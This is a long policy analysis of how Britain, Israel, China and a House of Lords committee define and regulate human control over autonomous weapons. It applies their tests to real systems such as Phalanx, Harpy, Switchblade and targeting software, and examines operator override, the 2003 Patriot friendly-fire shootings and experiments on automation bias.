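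In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on preventing weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. Two months later it joined 51 other states in a statement supporting an appropriate level of human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle. Like Britain's domestic policy, the statement does not specify how much involvement is appropriate. A similar phrase later entered the Geneva draft text.

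Goldie said in September 2022 that officials were still developing the concept. Their fullest account of it is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, whose rules cover everything from personnel software to weapons. The ministry describes an autonomous system there in words close to those of its withdrawn 2017 manual. This description has little effect on what the rules cover, because they apply to AI at any level of autonomy. They do not cover a weapon that attacks by itself but uses no AI.

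Under JSP 936, staff must state, for every agreed context, where people are involved in a system and who is ultimately responsible for its use. If the context changes, they must re-examine how people exercise control. This second requirement is probably the most useful in the rules, because an army that moved a munition from a desert to a town could not just rely on the arrangements it had made for the desert.

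Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* criticised the 2022 statement for not mentioning control over how long and how widely a weapon operates, or an understanding of the target profiles it uses. JSP 936 partly addresses this criticism by requiring staff to constrain an AI system's behaviour, through measures that may limit where, when or how it functions.

The Ministry of Defence has gone less far on target profiles. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on tests of the system's overall performance. A commander might then know that the munition misidentifies one radar in two hundred, but not which kinds of radar it misidentifies. The commander needs to know which kinds when there is an airport in the search area.

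The level of approval required depends on a rating of ethical risk. The highest-risk cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry gives special attention to AI used to apply physical force. But staff rate the risk that would remain if all the controls worked as intended, so a dangerous weapon with controls that look strong on paper may need approval only at a lower level. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, forces must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

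Staff may depart from a requirement that their system cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. In a cover note, the ministry says the rules are in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers these officers' first years of work.

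In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran, replying for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution that Britain had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO. She promised to keep promoting "safe, legal and ethical" use but did not mention human control or the Geneva expert group. A short written answer is poor evidence of a change in policy, but it shows that ministers can describe their approach without using the phrase that is supposed to be central to it.

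### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, states the principle more broadly, applying it to AI systems at all times. That wording could cover weapons that run on AI.

Burnham's statement concerns frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, and the possibility that such models will improve themselves without human direction. It does not mention weapons or the armed forces. Burnham was responding to a question about cyber-attacks and companies that use AI to improve AI, which the MP who asked it reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The context suggests that Burnham was not talking about weapons, so his call does not change British policy on them.

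The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Applying this to weapons would change the 2022 policy considerably, because that policy allows for munitions that have lost their data link and ship defences that fire faster than a person can react, and nobody can step in in either case.

Burnham's government is also buying more of these weapons and working on them with allies. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the government's defence investment plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. These decisions suggest that he does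 not want to require that someone be able to interrupt every AI weapon, since he would presumably have told the ministry before it spent the money.

### Whether a weapon could fail the standard

Burnham's guardrail requires, at a minimum, that someone be able to step in. The weapons policy sets no such minimum, so a critic could object that no weapon can fail it. In the earlier example, a munition without a data link searches a road for six hours while refugees arrive. Engineers designed it, lawyers reviewed it, and a trained officer chose the road and the hours. A critic would say that this human involvement did not suit a road that civilians might use, and the ministry could reply that it did. The policy has no limit on search time and no rule about data links that would settle the argument.

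The ministry's own expectations strengthen the objection. In JSP 936 it declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it says compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It admits that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that developers could make a given concept acceptable, if necessary by modifying the system or the larger set of systems around it.

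A weapon with untrained operators, or with nobody named as responsible for its use, would breach the ministry's rules, so it is an exaggeration to say that no weapon could fail the British standard. The government also calls the requirement of lawful and ethical effect "immutable", but that only sets a minimum for results, and the ministry mostly judges for itself whether a weapon meets it. It is fairer to object that outsiders could seldom tell when a weapon had failed.

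The government's best reply is that no fixed minimum would suit every weapon. The Lords committee itself acknowledged that setting a minimum means weighing the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long forces use the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argue that applying one definition of human control to every weapon and every use is generally either too permissive or too restrictive. Requiring a person to approve each target would disable a ship's missile defence, while always accepting parameters set in advance as enough would permit the munition over the crowded road.

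But Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the Dutch view that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack too permissive. British policy accepts something similar wherever officials decide that parameters are enough. The argument against a single formula justifies varying the minimum level of human control between weapons, but not having no minimum at all.

The government could require a working abort command for attacks in places where civilians are likely to be, but only limits on time and area for missile defence at sea. It has already said that missile defence at sea may justify more autonomy than operations in a city, so it would mainly have to make that distinction binding. It could also follow the Pentagon in requiring limits on time and area for every autonomous weapon, while letting the hours and distances vary.

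Ministers could make the present policy easier to check without setting a minimum level of human involvement. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the government implements military AI. JSP 936 already requires staff to record where people are involved in each system and who is accountable for its use. If the ministry published those records with the secret details removed, Parliament could at least ask, for example, why a munition that flies over a road for six hours has no data link.

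## Five kinds of weapon judged by each position

Israel judges a weapon by the setting in which a force uses it, China by five characteristics, the House of Lords committee by what the weapon can do without an operator, and the British government by whether people are suitably involved. Applying all four tests to the same weapons makes the differences easiest to see.

The first of the five cases covers Phalanx, a ship's gun, and Iron Dome, an Israeli missile-defence battery, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. The second is Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds and attacks radars by itself. The third is the Switchblade 300, a small American drone that dives on a target its operator has approved. The fourth covers the Gospel and Lavender, programs that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to propose targets for people to approve. The fifth is a hypothetical weapon that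 learns in the field and accepts no orders after launch.

| Weapon | Israel | China | Lords committee | British government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx or Iron Dome in automatic mode | Lawful in a suitable setting | Acceptable if the crew can stop it at any time | Fully autonomous | Permitted, since fast defences may need more autonomy |
| Harpy, launched into a set area | Lawful or unlawful depending on the area and its limits | In neither class if nobody can recall it | Fully autonomous | Permitted if officials think the limits set before launch are enough |
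| Switchblade 300, attacking a chosen target | Lawful if the attack on that target is | Acceptable while the operator can abort, otherwise in neither class | Partially autonomous | Permitted with a trained operator |
| Software that proposes targets | Not an autonomous weapon; the law binds whoever approves the strike | In neither class, because it carries no lethal payload | In neither class, on the ordinary reading | Not an autonomous weapon, but the rules on military AI apply |
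| Learning weapon that nobody can stop | Depends on the setting, but hard to use lawfully near civilians | Banned only if it also kills indiscriminately, otherwise in neither class | Fully autonomous | Probably rejected |

The governments and the committee have not classified most of these weapons, so the entries follow from the wording of their tests. China's proposed ban would cover none of the existing weapons. The software is not an autonomous weapon under any of the four tests, although some critics consider it the most urgent case.

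### A ship's gun and a missile-defence battery

Phalanx can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the Ministry of Defence's *More Phalanx systems for Royal Navy*. The ministry calls the gun "fully automatic" but also says that it works under a trained operator. Both can be true because the crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode. Watts told the Lords that the gun can track up to six targets at once.

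Israel used Iron Dome more cautiously, at least in 2018, when INSS reported that a person had to approve each interceptor launch even though the battery had autonomous capabilities and fired at objects, not people. INSS attributed such requirements to a decision in principle by the countries that use air defences, so the approval requirement was a policy, not a technical limit.

The Lords definition depends on what a weapon *can* do, so Iron Dome would qualify even while an Israeli officer approves every launch. Phalanx seemed more doubtful because the definition includes the words "with lethal force" and nobody is aboard a missile. In March 2026, an MP asked whether the gun may also shoot at crewed aircraft. In the Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2026), the minister Luke Pollard replied that forces would consider such use case by case, in line with international law. A gun that may fire at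 a crewed helicopter can use lethal force on any reading. Pollard did not say whether Phalanx may fire at crewed aircraft in automatic mode.

When the Lords committee asked the witness Verity Coyle, who supports a ban, about systems such as Phalanx, Coyle replied, "If it is targeting humans, yes", according to the UK Defence Journal. Whether Coyle would ban the gun therefore also depends on what the crew lets it shoot at.

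China would probably accept both systems, because they defend against objects and their crews can, at least formally, suspend them by switching off the automatic mode. But if a sailor takes two seconds to react to a mistake, the gun will have fired 150 rounds before it stops. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that decades of using such air defences have gradually reduced meaningful human control.

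Under Israel's test, whether a ship's automatic mode is lawful depends mainly on where the ship is. A mode that is lawful in the open sea might be unlawful in a narrow strait under a busy air corridor, where the captain might have to require approval for each engagement.

British ministers reach much the same result, accepting more autonomy in fast defensive systems, but it is hard to find out how they reach it. In 2014 the MP Nia Griffith asked how the ministry defined the necessary level of human control for the Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence (2014) replied that command decisions and rules of engagement govern such systems, but did not specify a level. Twelve years later an MP asked which directive authorises the gun's fully automated use. Al Carns, another defence minister, answered in the Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2026) that the ministry does not disclose such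 directives because they are operationally sensitive.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly when the gun fires by itself could try to exploit that knowledge. But the United States has disclosed more. Watts notes that it gave the Geneva expert group an overview of a system that defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells, and explained which functions are automatic and what the operators do.

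### Harpy

Harpy is the closest real equivalent of the radar-hunting munition in the earlier examples. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. The company's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), which is the source of that description, also uses the term "Fire and Forget".

It is less clear whether anyone can recall a Harpy after launch. IAI's Harpy brochure does not mention an abort command. *HAROP* (2025), IAI's brochure from the same month for a related munition, advertises an "attack and abort capability" and a person who supervises the mission remotely. This suggests that Harpy has no abort command, because companies usually advertise such a feature, but it is not proof. An army could also have a version that differs from the one in the Harpy brochure.

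If nobody can recall Harpy, it falls between China's two classes, like the radar-hunting munition without a data link. China would neither ban it nor regard it as under human control. If Harpy has an abort command, China might accept it, provided that someone stays in contact with it throughout the flight. China may itself own weapons that fall into this gap, since it has bought munitions of the Harpy and Harop family, according to foreign sources cited by INSS.

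For Israel, whether a Harpy attack is lawful depends mostly on the area the weapon is sent to search. IAI advertises that a force can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. This is useful against a radar that moves or is switched on only briefly, but it means that before launch the commander can examine only the search area as a whole, not the surroundings of a particular radar. The larger the area, the harder it is to know that every radar in it is military and that no one lives next to one.

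Under the Lords definition, Harpy is fully autonomous whether it flies over a desert or a city, and whether or not it has an abort command. In the committee's view, full autonomy would not make it unlawful.

The British government uses "fully autonomous" in a different sense. In its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which answered the same request as Israel's 2024 submission, Britain again said that it had no such weapons. This time it defined them as weapons that "operate without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability, and said that no state should develop or deploy them.

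Under that explanation, ministers could buy Harpy and still truthfully say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, if they thought that limits on its area, hours and targets gave an officer enough control. The Lords committee would call Harpy fully autonomous. The explanation tells outsiders what the British assurance means but hardly helps them check it, because the ministry decides what human involvement is appropriate.

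The verdict on Mini Harpy, a smaller version, depends on whether a weapon is judged by its abilities or by its use. It weighs 50 kilograms, has a range of 100 kilometres and carries a camera as well as a radar seeker. IAI offers it with a person in the loop or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option", and says it can abort an attack and try again. Under the Lords definition, it is fully autonomous in both modes. Israel and the British government would judge the mode an army actually used. China could class it as acceptable while an operator is in contact, but it would no longer fit that class once the operator could not suspend it.

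### A drone that attacks a target its operator chose

The Switchblade 300 weighs about 2.5 kilograms, fits in a soldier's backpack and flies about ten kilometres. Its cameras and software can recognise objects and follow a moving target. Watts reports that AeroVironment, the manufacturer, says the operator must approve each strike and can "wave off" the drone if, for example, a civilian walks into the area.

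Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, found that manufacturers of loitering munitions usually advertise that an operator authorises the strike, watches through a two-way datalink and can abort. They conclude that such munitions do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the strike.

The four positions mostly agree with them. The Lords committee would call the Switchblade partially autonomous, because the drone handles the interception but a person approves the target. Israel told the expert group in September 2026 that the critical judgment is the choice of the specific target, so it would probably not regard the drone as an autonomous weapon. The attack would still have to meet the same legal requirements as an attack with a rifle. The British government has ordered an unspecified number of Switchblades.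 An air power manual that the ministry updated in 2022 says Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft, which is consistent with the order as long as an operator approves the strikes.

Under China's position, the drone's status can change during flight. The drone is acceptable while the operator can call it off, because people control it and can suspend it. If the enemy jams the radio link three seconds before impact and the drone continues on its own towards the vehicle it was tracking, nobody can suspend it, so it no longer meets China's description of an acceptable weapon. It does not meet the description of a banned one either, because it is still heading for the target a person chose. Falling between the two descriptions is little cause for concern in those three seconds, which resemble the flight of an ordinary guided missile, but it would be more worrying if the drone could go on searching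 for an hour.

An operator may be unable to abort an attack even if the manufacturer says the weapon resists jamming. IAI says that Harop is immune to the jamming of satellite navigation, so the munition can still determine its position. But the operator's order to abort travels over a separate link, which the enemy may be able to jam.

Accounts of Harop differ on basic facts. IAI now says it can search for targets with a camera for nine hours and that a person supervises the attack. INSS wrote in 2018 that munitions of this family could also find radars by their signals and destroy them without human involvement. The two descriptions may refer to different versions or modes. INSS adds that a Harop reportedly killed seven people in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used it, and that some people consider them the first victims of a "killer robot". Nobody has established publicly whether the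 munition was operating by itself. Without that fact, an outsider could not say how Israel, China or the British government should classify the attack, though the Lords test would depend only on the munition's capabilities.

Those capabilities may change without much notice. AeroVironment officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with Switchblade "pretty much exists today". If the company added that technology in an update, every upgraded drone would become fully autonomous under the Lords definition. Watts, who has catalogued many such weapons, warns that researchers generally cannot verify what the operator does during a strike.

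### Software that proposes targets

In a working paper submitted in November 2024 to the annual meeting of the treaty's parties, the State of Palestine (2024) called Israel's use of AI and autonomous weapons against Palestinians an "extremely urgent real-life case". It complained that many states, including some that claim to champion regulation, preferred to talk about theory. It named two systems, the Gospel and Lavender. According to press reports, the Gospel is mainly used to propose buildings to bomb, and Lavender is used to propose people as targets.

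The State of Palestine called the widespread use of these programs the main reason for the large number of civilians killed in Gaza. It offered no evidence to separate the effect of the software from that of other decisions, such as which bombs to use or how many civilian deaths to accept for a given target. A commander could make those decisions badly with a list of targets drawn up by hand. But software can supply many more targets than analysts could, and striking them all may kill more people even if each decision is no worse than before.

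Others also thought the expert group was not keeping up with events. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *General statement* (2024) told delegates that algorithms were already heavily involved in choosing and even engaging targets in Ukraine and Gaza, "with varying levels of actual human oversight". According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, one reason for the delay is that researchers at first examined military AI mainly in weapons that could attack by themselves, and its use in targeting decisions has spread since then.

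In its general statements, Israel says that people make the decisions. According to INSS, Israel told the expert group in April 2018 that it was a mistake to say a weapon "makes the decisions" or that no human judgment was involved in its use. In 2025 Israel told the UN that states should use military AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control", that personnel should take appropriate care and that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. It did not mention the Gospel, Lavender or Gaza. The main dispute is therefore whether officers who approved targets checked the evidence for each one or mostly accepted what the software proposed.

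The software's classification does not depend on the answer to that question under any of the four tests. Suppose one officer spends an afternoon examining drone footage of a house before approving a strike, and another approves twenty strikes in ten minutes. In both cases a program proposed the target, a person approved it and a pilot dropped the bomb, so the attack may not have involved an autonomous weapon.

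Software that proposes people to bomb is plainly part of the kill chain, but it fits none of China's classes, because they cover only weapons platforms with a lethal payload.

The Lords committee's definition of a partially autonomous weapon comes closer to covering Lavender. It includes systems with "decision-making autonomy" in identification and classification, which fairly describes what Lavender reportedly does. Read literally, the definition might cover the software, particularly if the program, the officer and the aircraft count as a single weapon system. On the ordinary reading, though, a program on a headquarters computer is not a weapon system, and it cannot be fully autonomous because it does not attack anything.

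A weapon that falls outside a definition must still be used lawfully. Israel holds that the type and level of human input must be considered when judging whether an attack is lawful, which puts the two officers in very different positions. The one who approved twenty strikes in ten minutes may have failed to do what was feasible to verify the targets. Israel's contextual test is therefore more useful here than a definition, but it depends on someone outside the military finding out how the officers worked.

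British policy is the only one of the four with administrative rules that clearly apply to such software. A British headquarters using a program like Lavender would have to record where people were involved and who was responsible, but the rules set no minimum time for an officer to look at each proposal.

The State of Palestine's proposals on autonomous weapons might not restrict its own main example, Lavender. It asked for a binding treaty, above all to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and for a moratorium on developing them until states agree on safeguards. If the treaty used a definition like the Pentagon's or the ICRC's, an army could keep using software like Lavender as long as an officer approved each strike. Such a treaty would also not cover the quadcopters the State of Palestine described, since it called them remote-controlled. The State of Palestine also demanded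 an arms embargo on Israel and a ban on selling it surveillance technology, and these would not depend on the treaty's definition.

### A weapon that learns and accepts no orders

A hypothetical munition searches for and attacks military vehicles over a large area for three days. It starts with a stored description of the vehicles and revises it based on what it encounters. It has no radio link after launch, so nobody can correct it, recall it or find out how the description has changed.

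This weapon has only four of the five characteristics that define the weapons China wants to ban, so the ban would not cover it. It does not kill indiscriminately in China's extreme sense, because it still attacks only what it classifies as military vehicles, even if by the third day that includes any lorry with a canvas cover. If it eventually attacked everything that moved, it would have all five, but nobody could have shown before launch that this would happen.

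If engineers had built the munition from the start to attack everything, China's ban would clearly apply, but so would existing law.

Israel has no objection in principle to munitions that learn, since it does not treat predictability as a legal rule and accepts some updates without human involvement. A navy might lawfully use a learning torpedo in a closed stretch of sea that contained only enemy warships, because any ship it wrongly learned to attack would still be an enemy warship. On land, the commander would have to judge at launch whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, without knowing what the munition would attack two days later, and there are few inhabited places where anyone could honestly make that judgment.

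The Lords definition puts this munition in the same class as Phalanx and Harpy, because learning and the lack of an off switch don't affect the classification. This is harmless as long as the class is only used to mark weapons for scrutiny. It would be a serious defect in a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, because the ban would treat Phalanx, a gun that has protected ships for decades, the same as a munition whose behaviour no one can foresee.

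The British government would probably reject the munition, although it has no rule against weapons that learn or that operate without a link. Its submission to the UN says that people who decide to use a weapon must understand its expected effect, and this munition may learn to do things that nobody expected. The government also expects a new legal review after material changes, but this munition would make such changes in flight, when no lawyer could examine them and no commander could withdraw it from service pending a review.

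## Whether people can override a highly autonomous weapon

China calls a weapon acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time, and the House of Lords committee wanted operators to be able to override a weapon's decisions. Both positions assume that a person can step in after an attack has begun. To do so, an operator needs a communication link to the weapon, enough time to use it, enough information to recognise a mistake, and the ability and willingness to question the weapon's decisions. If any of these is missing, a supervised weapon will attack as it would without supervision.

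### How each condition fails

An operator a hundred kilometres away can reach a munition only by radio, and enemy jamming or hills may block the signal. If its designers program it to abandon its attack when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, so an army has a strong reason to let it carry on without contact. A ship's gun hardly has this problem, since the crew is on the same ship.

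Some weapons have no link to a human operator. In the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Taddeo calls a kill switch "crucial" and says that people must by default have a way to stop the machine, but acknowledges that with some weapons nobody can intervene after deployment.

An operator can override the weapon only between the moment they could notice a problem and the last moment an abort order would still work. In that time, they have to notice the problem, work out what is happening, decide and act. Long quiet shifts make noticing harder. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that after two fatal mistakes in 2003 an American general asked how to keep air-defence crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory,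 thinks it unrealistic to expect this of anyone. People are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over at the right moment.

Even an alert operator with plenty of time may not know that anything is wrong. Operators often see a symbol on a screen, not the target itself, and the symbol may come from the same software that chose the target. If it does, comparing the symbol with the software's choice can't confirm that the choice was right. The operator needs another source, such as a different kind of sensor, a pilot nearby or a headquarters with a wider view.

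An enemy can also corrupt the information. Taddeo told the Lords that an attacker may alter an AI system's behaviour enough to gain an advantage, but not enough for its users to notice in time. Taddeo proposed running a copy of the system under controlled conditions and raising an alarm whenever the two behave too differently. This would be expensive, and if nobody can recall a weapon after launch, the alarm will help only with later launches.

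Finally, the operator may see evidence of a mistake and still accept the machine's proposal. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Rank and blame can strengthen it. An operator who cancels a correct warning may get colleagues killed, but can defend acting on a false one by saying that the procedure required it. Taddeo warned that staff who have neither proper training nor an assurance that they may disagree tend to repeat the machine's output, especially under stress.

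### An illustration in seconds

In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects six missiles 20 kilometres away, all flying towards the ship at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. They will arrive together in about 29 seconds (20,000 divided by 680). If one operator has to check them all and needs 5 seconds for each, the operator can check only five before they arrive.

Even this is an overestimate, because the ship has to fire before the missile arrives. If it must launch its interceptor at least 10 seconds before impact, the operator has at most 19 seconds and can check at most three targets.

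Suppose that 50 drones attack a base. Checking them all would take one operator 250 seconds. If the drones fly at 50 metres a second and the radar first detects them at 5 kilometres, they arrive in 100 seconds, by which time the operator will have checked 20. Three operators could check all 50 if they divided the work well. One operator could also check them all if the radar detected the drones at 12.5 kilometres. The time people have therefore depends on the sensors and staff an army pays for, as well as on the speed of the attack.

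The 30 drones that nobody has checked will reach the base if the gun needs an operator's approval for each shot. If the gun instead fires unless the operator stops it, it will shoot at all 30, and one of them may be a friendly drone on its way home.

More staff would not help if the enemy has jammed a munition's link to its operator. Suppose the munition can search a road for an hour and loses contact after ten minutes. Ten minutes later, the operator learns from another aircraft's camera that refugees have reached the road. The operator has up to 40 minutes to act and wants to stop the attack, but has no way to do so. Only limits set before launch, such as a shorter search or an instruction to break off when contact is lost, can protect the refugees.

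### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people. According to Hawley, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

The army had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many friendly aircraft fly, and the army at first advised against using the automatic mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

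On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched.

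The Tornado's transponder should have answered, but it had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

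The British inquiry does not name the mode, but it says the crew launched the missile. Hawley attributes both shootings to the army's reliance on automatic mode. If the British inquiry is right, the Tornado shooting shows that requiring a person to fire is not enough, because the crew controlled the weapon but had little time and very poor information.

The crew also had little reason to doubt the system. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust it. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so it is hard to blame them for not waiting. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed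 the rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed those rules among eight contributory factors.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's explanation. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Several people in three places could have objected, but each new report gave them more reason not to.

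Hawley gives a different account. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired, but had left the batteries in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor searched for the missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

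In this account, the step that was supposed to give people more control caused the launch, because the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Hawley adds that an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Neither account gives the total time available, but both describe people deciding in a hurry while misunderstanding the situation.

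The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that Patriot intercepted all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged. Its other two engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 4,000, it would have raised about ten false alarms, roughly as many as there were real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time, even though the software classified 99.975% of friendly flights correctly.

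The board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the army had not lengthened their training much and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script.

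Friendly fire of this kind has happened again since the Iraq war. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had just faced a volley of Houthi drones and missiles that came earlier than expected. The navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use it, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

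### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Researchers can use experiments to measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine, although the participants know that nobody will die. This rate cannot be calculated from accidents alone, because nobody investigates the cases in which an operator correctly overruled the machine.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated decisions about drone strikes with 135 people from a university and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random.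 They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Its advice was worthless, so this made them less accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

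Participants could take as long as they liked over the final picture, so lack of time does not explain the result. Uncertainty explains more of it. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Operators may therefore be least likely to resist a machine when they cannot see the target clearly, which is when their independent judgement would be most useful.

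The participants were not soldiers, however, and the researchers deliberately made the task ambiguous and did not try to reproduce military procedures. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was random. A crew that had trained with such a system for months would presumably discover this.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people closer to the military. In 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and parts of some aircraft were hidden. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar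 age and education from nine countries who did the same task in 2022.

The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the cases where they received advice, and the civilians in 23%. Both groups changed it most often when the advice supposedly came from a well-tested AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may help people trust AI about as much as it deserves.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. The percentages combine cases of good and bad advice, and changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did barely better than guessing and so had more reason to listen to someone else. The difference between the groups may reflect the cadets' knowledge of aircraft as much as resistance to machines.

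Other research also suggests that expertise matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work like their own, which included all four that found no bias. It would therefore be wrong to assume that trained operators will reverse two-thirds of their judgements. But the Patriot crews were trained operators doing their own jobs, and the army had taught them to trust the machine.

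### Suspension, training and limits set in advance

China's requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" mainly concerns the communication link between operator and weapon. Patriot comes close to meeting it even in automatic mode, since operators can halt a launch or abort the interceptor in flight, yet it killed three allied airmen. China also requires acceptable weapons to be reliable, so it could argue that Patriot failed that requirement. But the crews did not stop Patriot because they believed it was reliable. To be useful, China's standard would have to specify how much time the operator needs and what the operator must be able to see.

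In recommendation 12, the Lords committee addresses what China leaves out. The committee calls for training that gives operators the technical knowledge, "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary", and that also covers human agency and the law. The UK Government largely accepted the recommendation. The Patriot inquiries and the West Point experiment give it some support. Training can teach operators which mistakes a system tends to make, and officers can make clear that nobody will be punished for an honest objection.

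But training cannot restore a jammed link or add time when only 29 seconds are available. Hawley also doubts that it can fully prepare people to intervene in rare emergencies, because simulators struggle to reproduce them and people lose skills while the machine does the work. In Hawley's experience, the American requirement for "positive human control" over air defences often meant little more than having someone at the console. Hawley argues that an automated system with an untrained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

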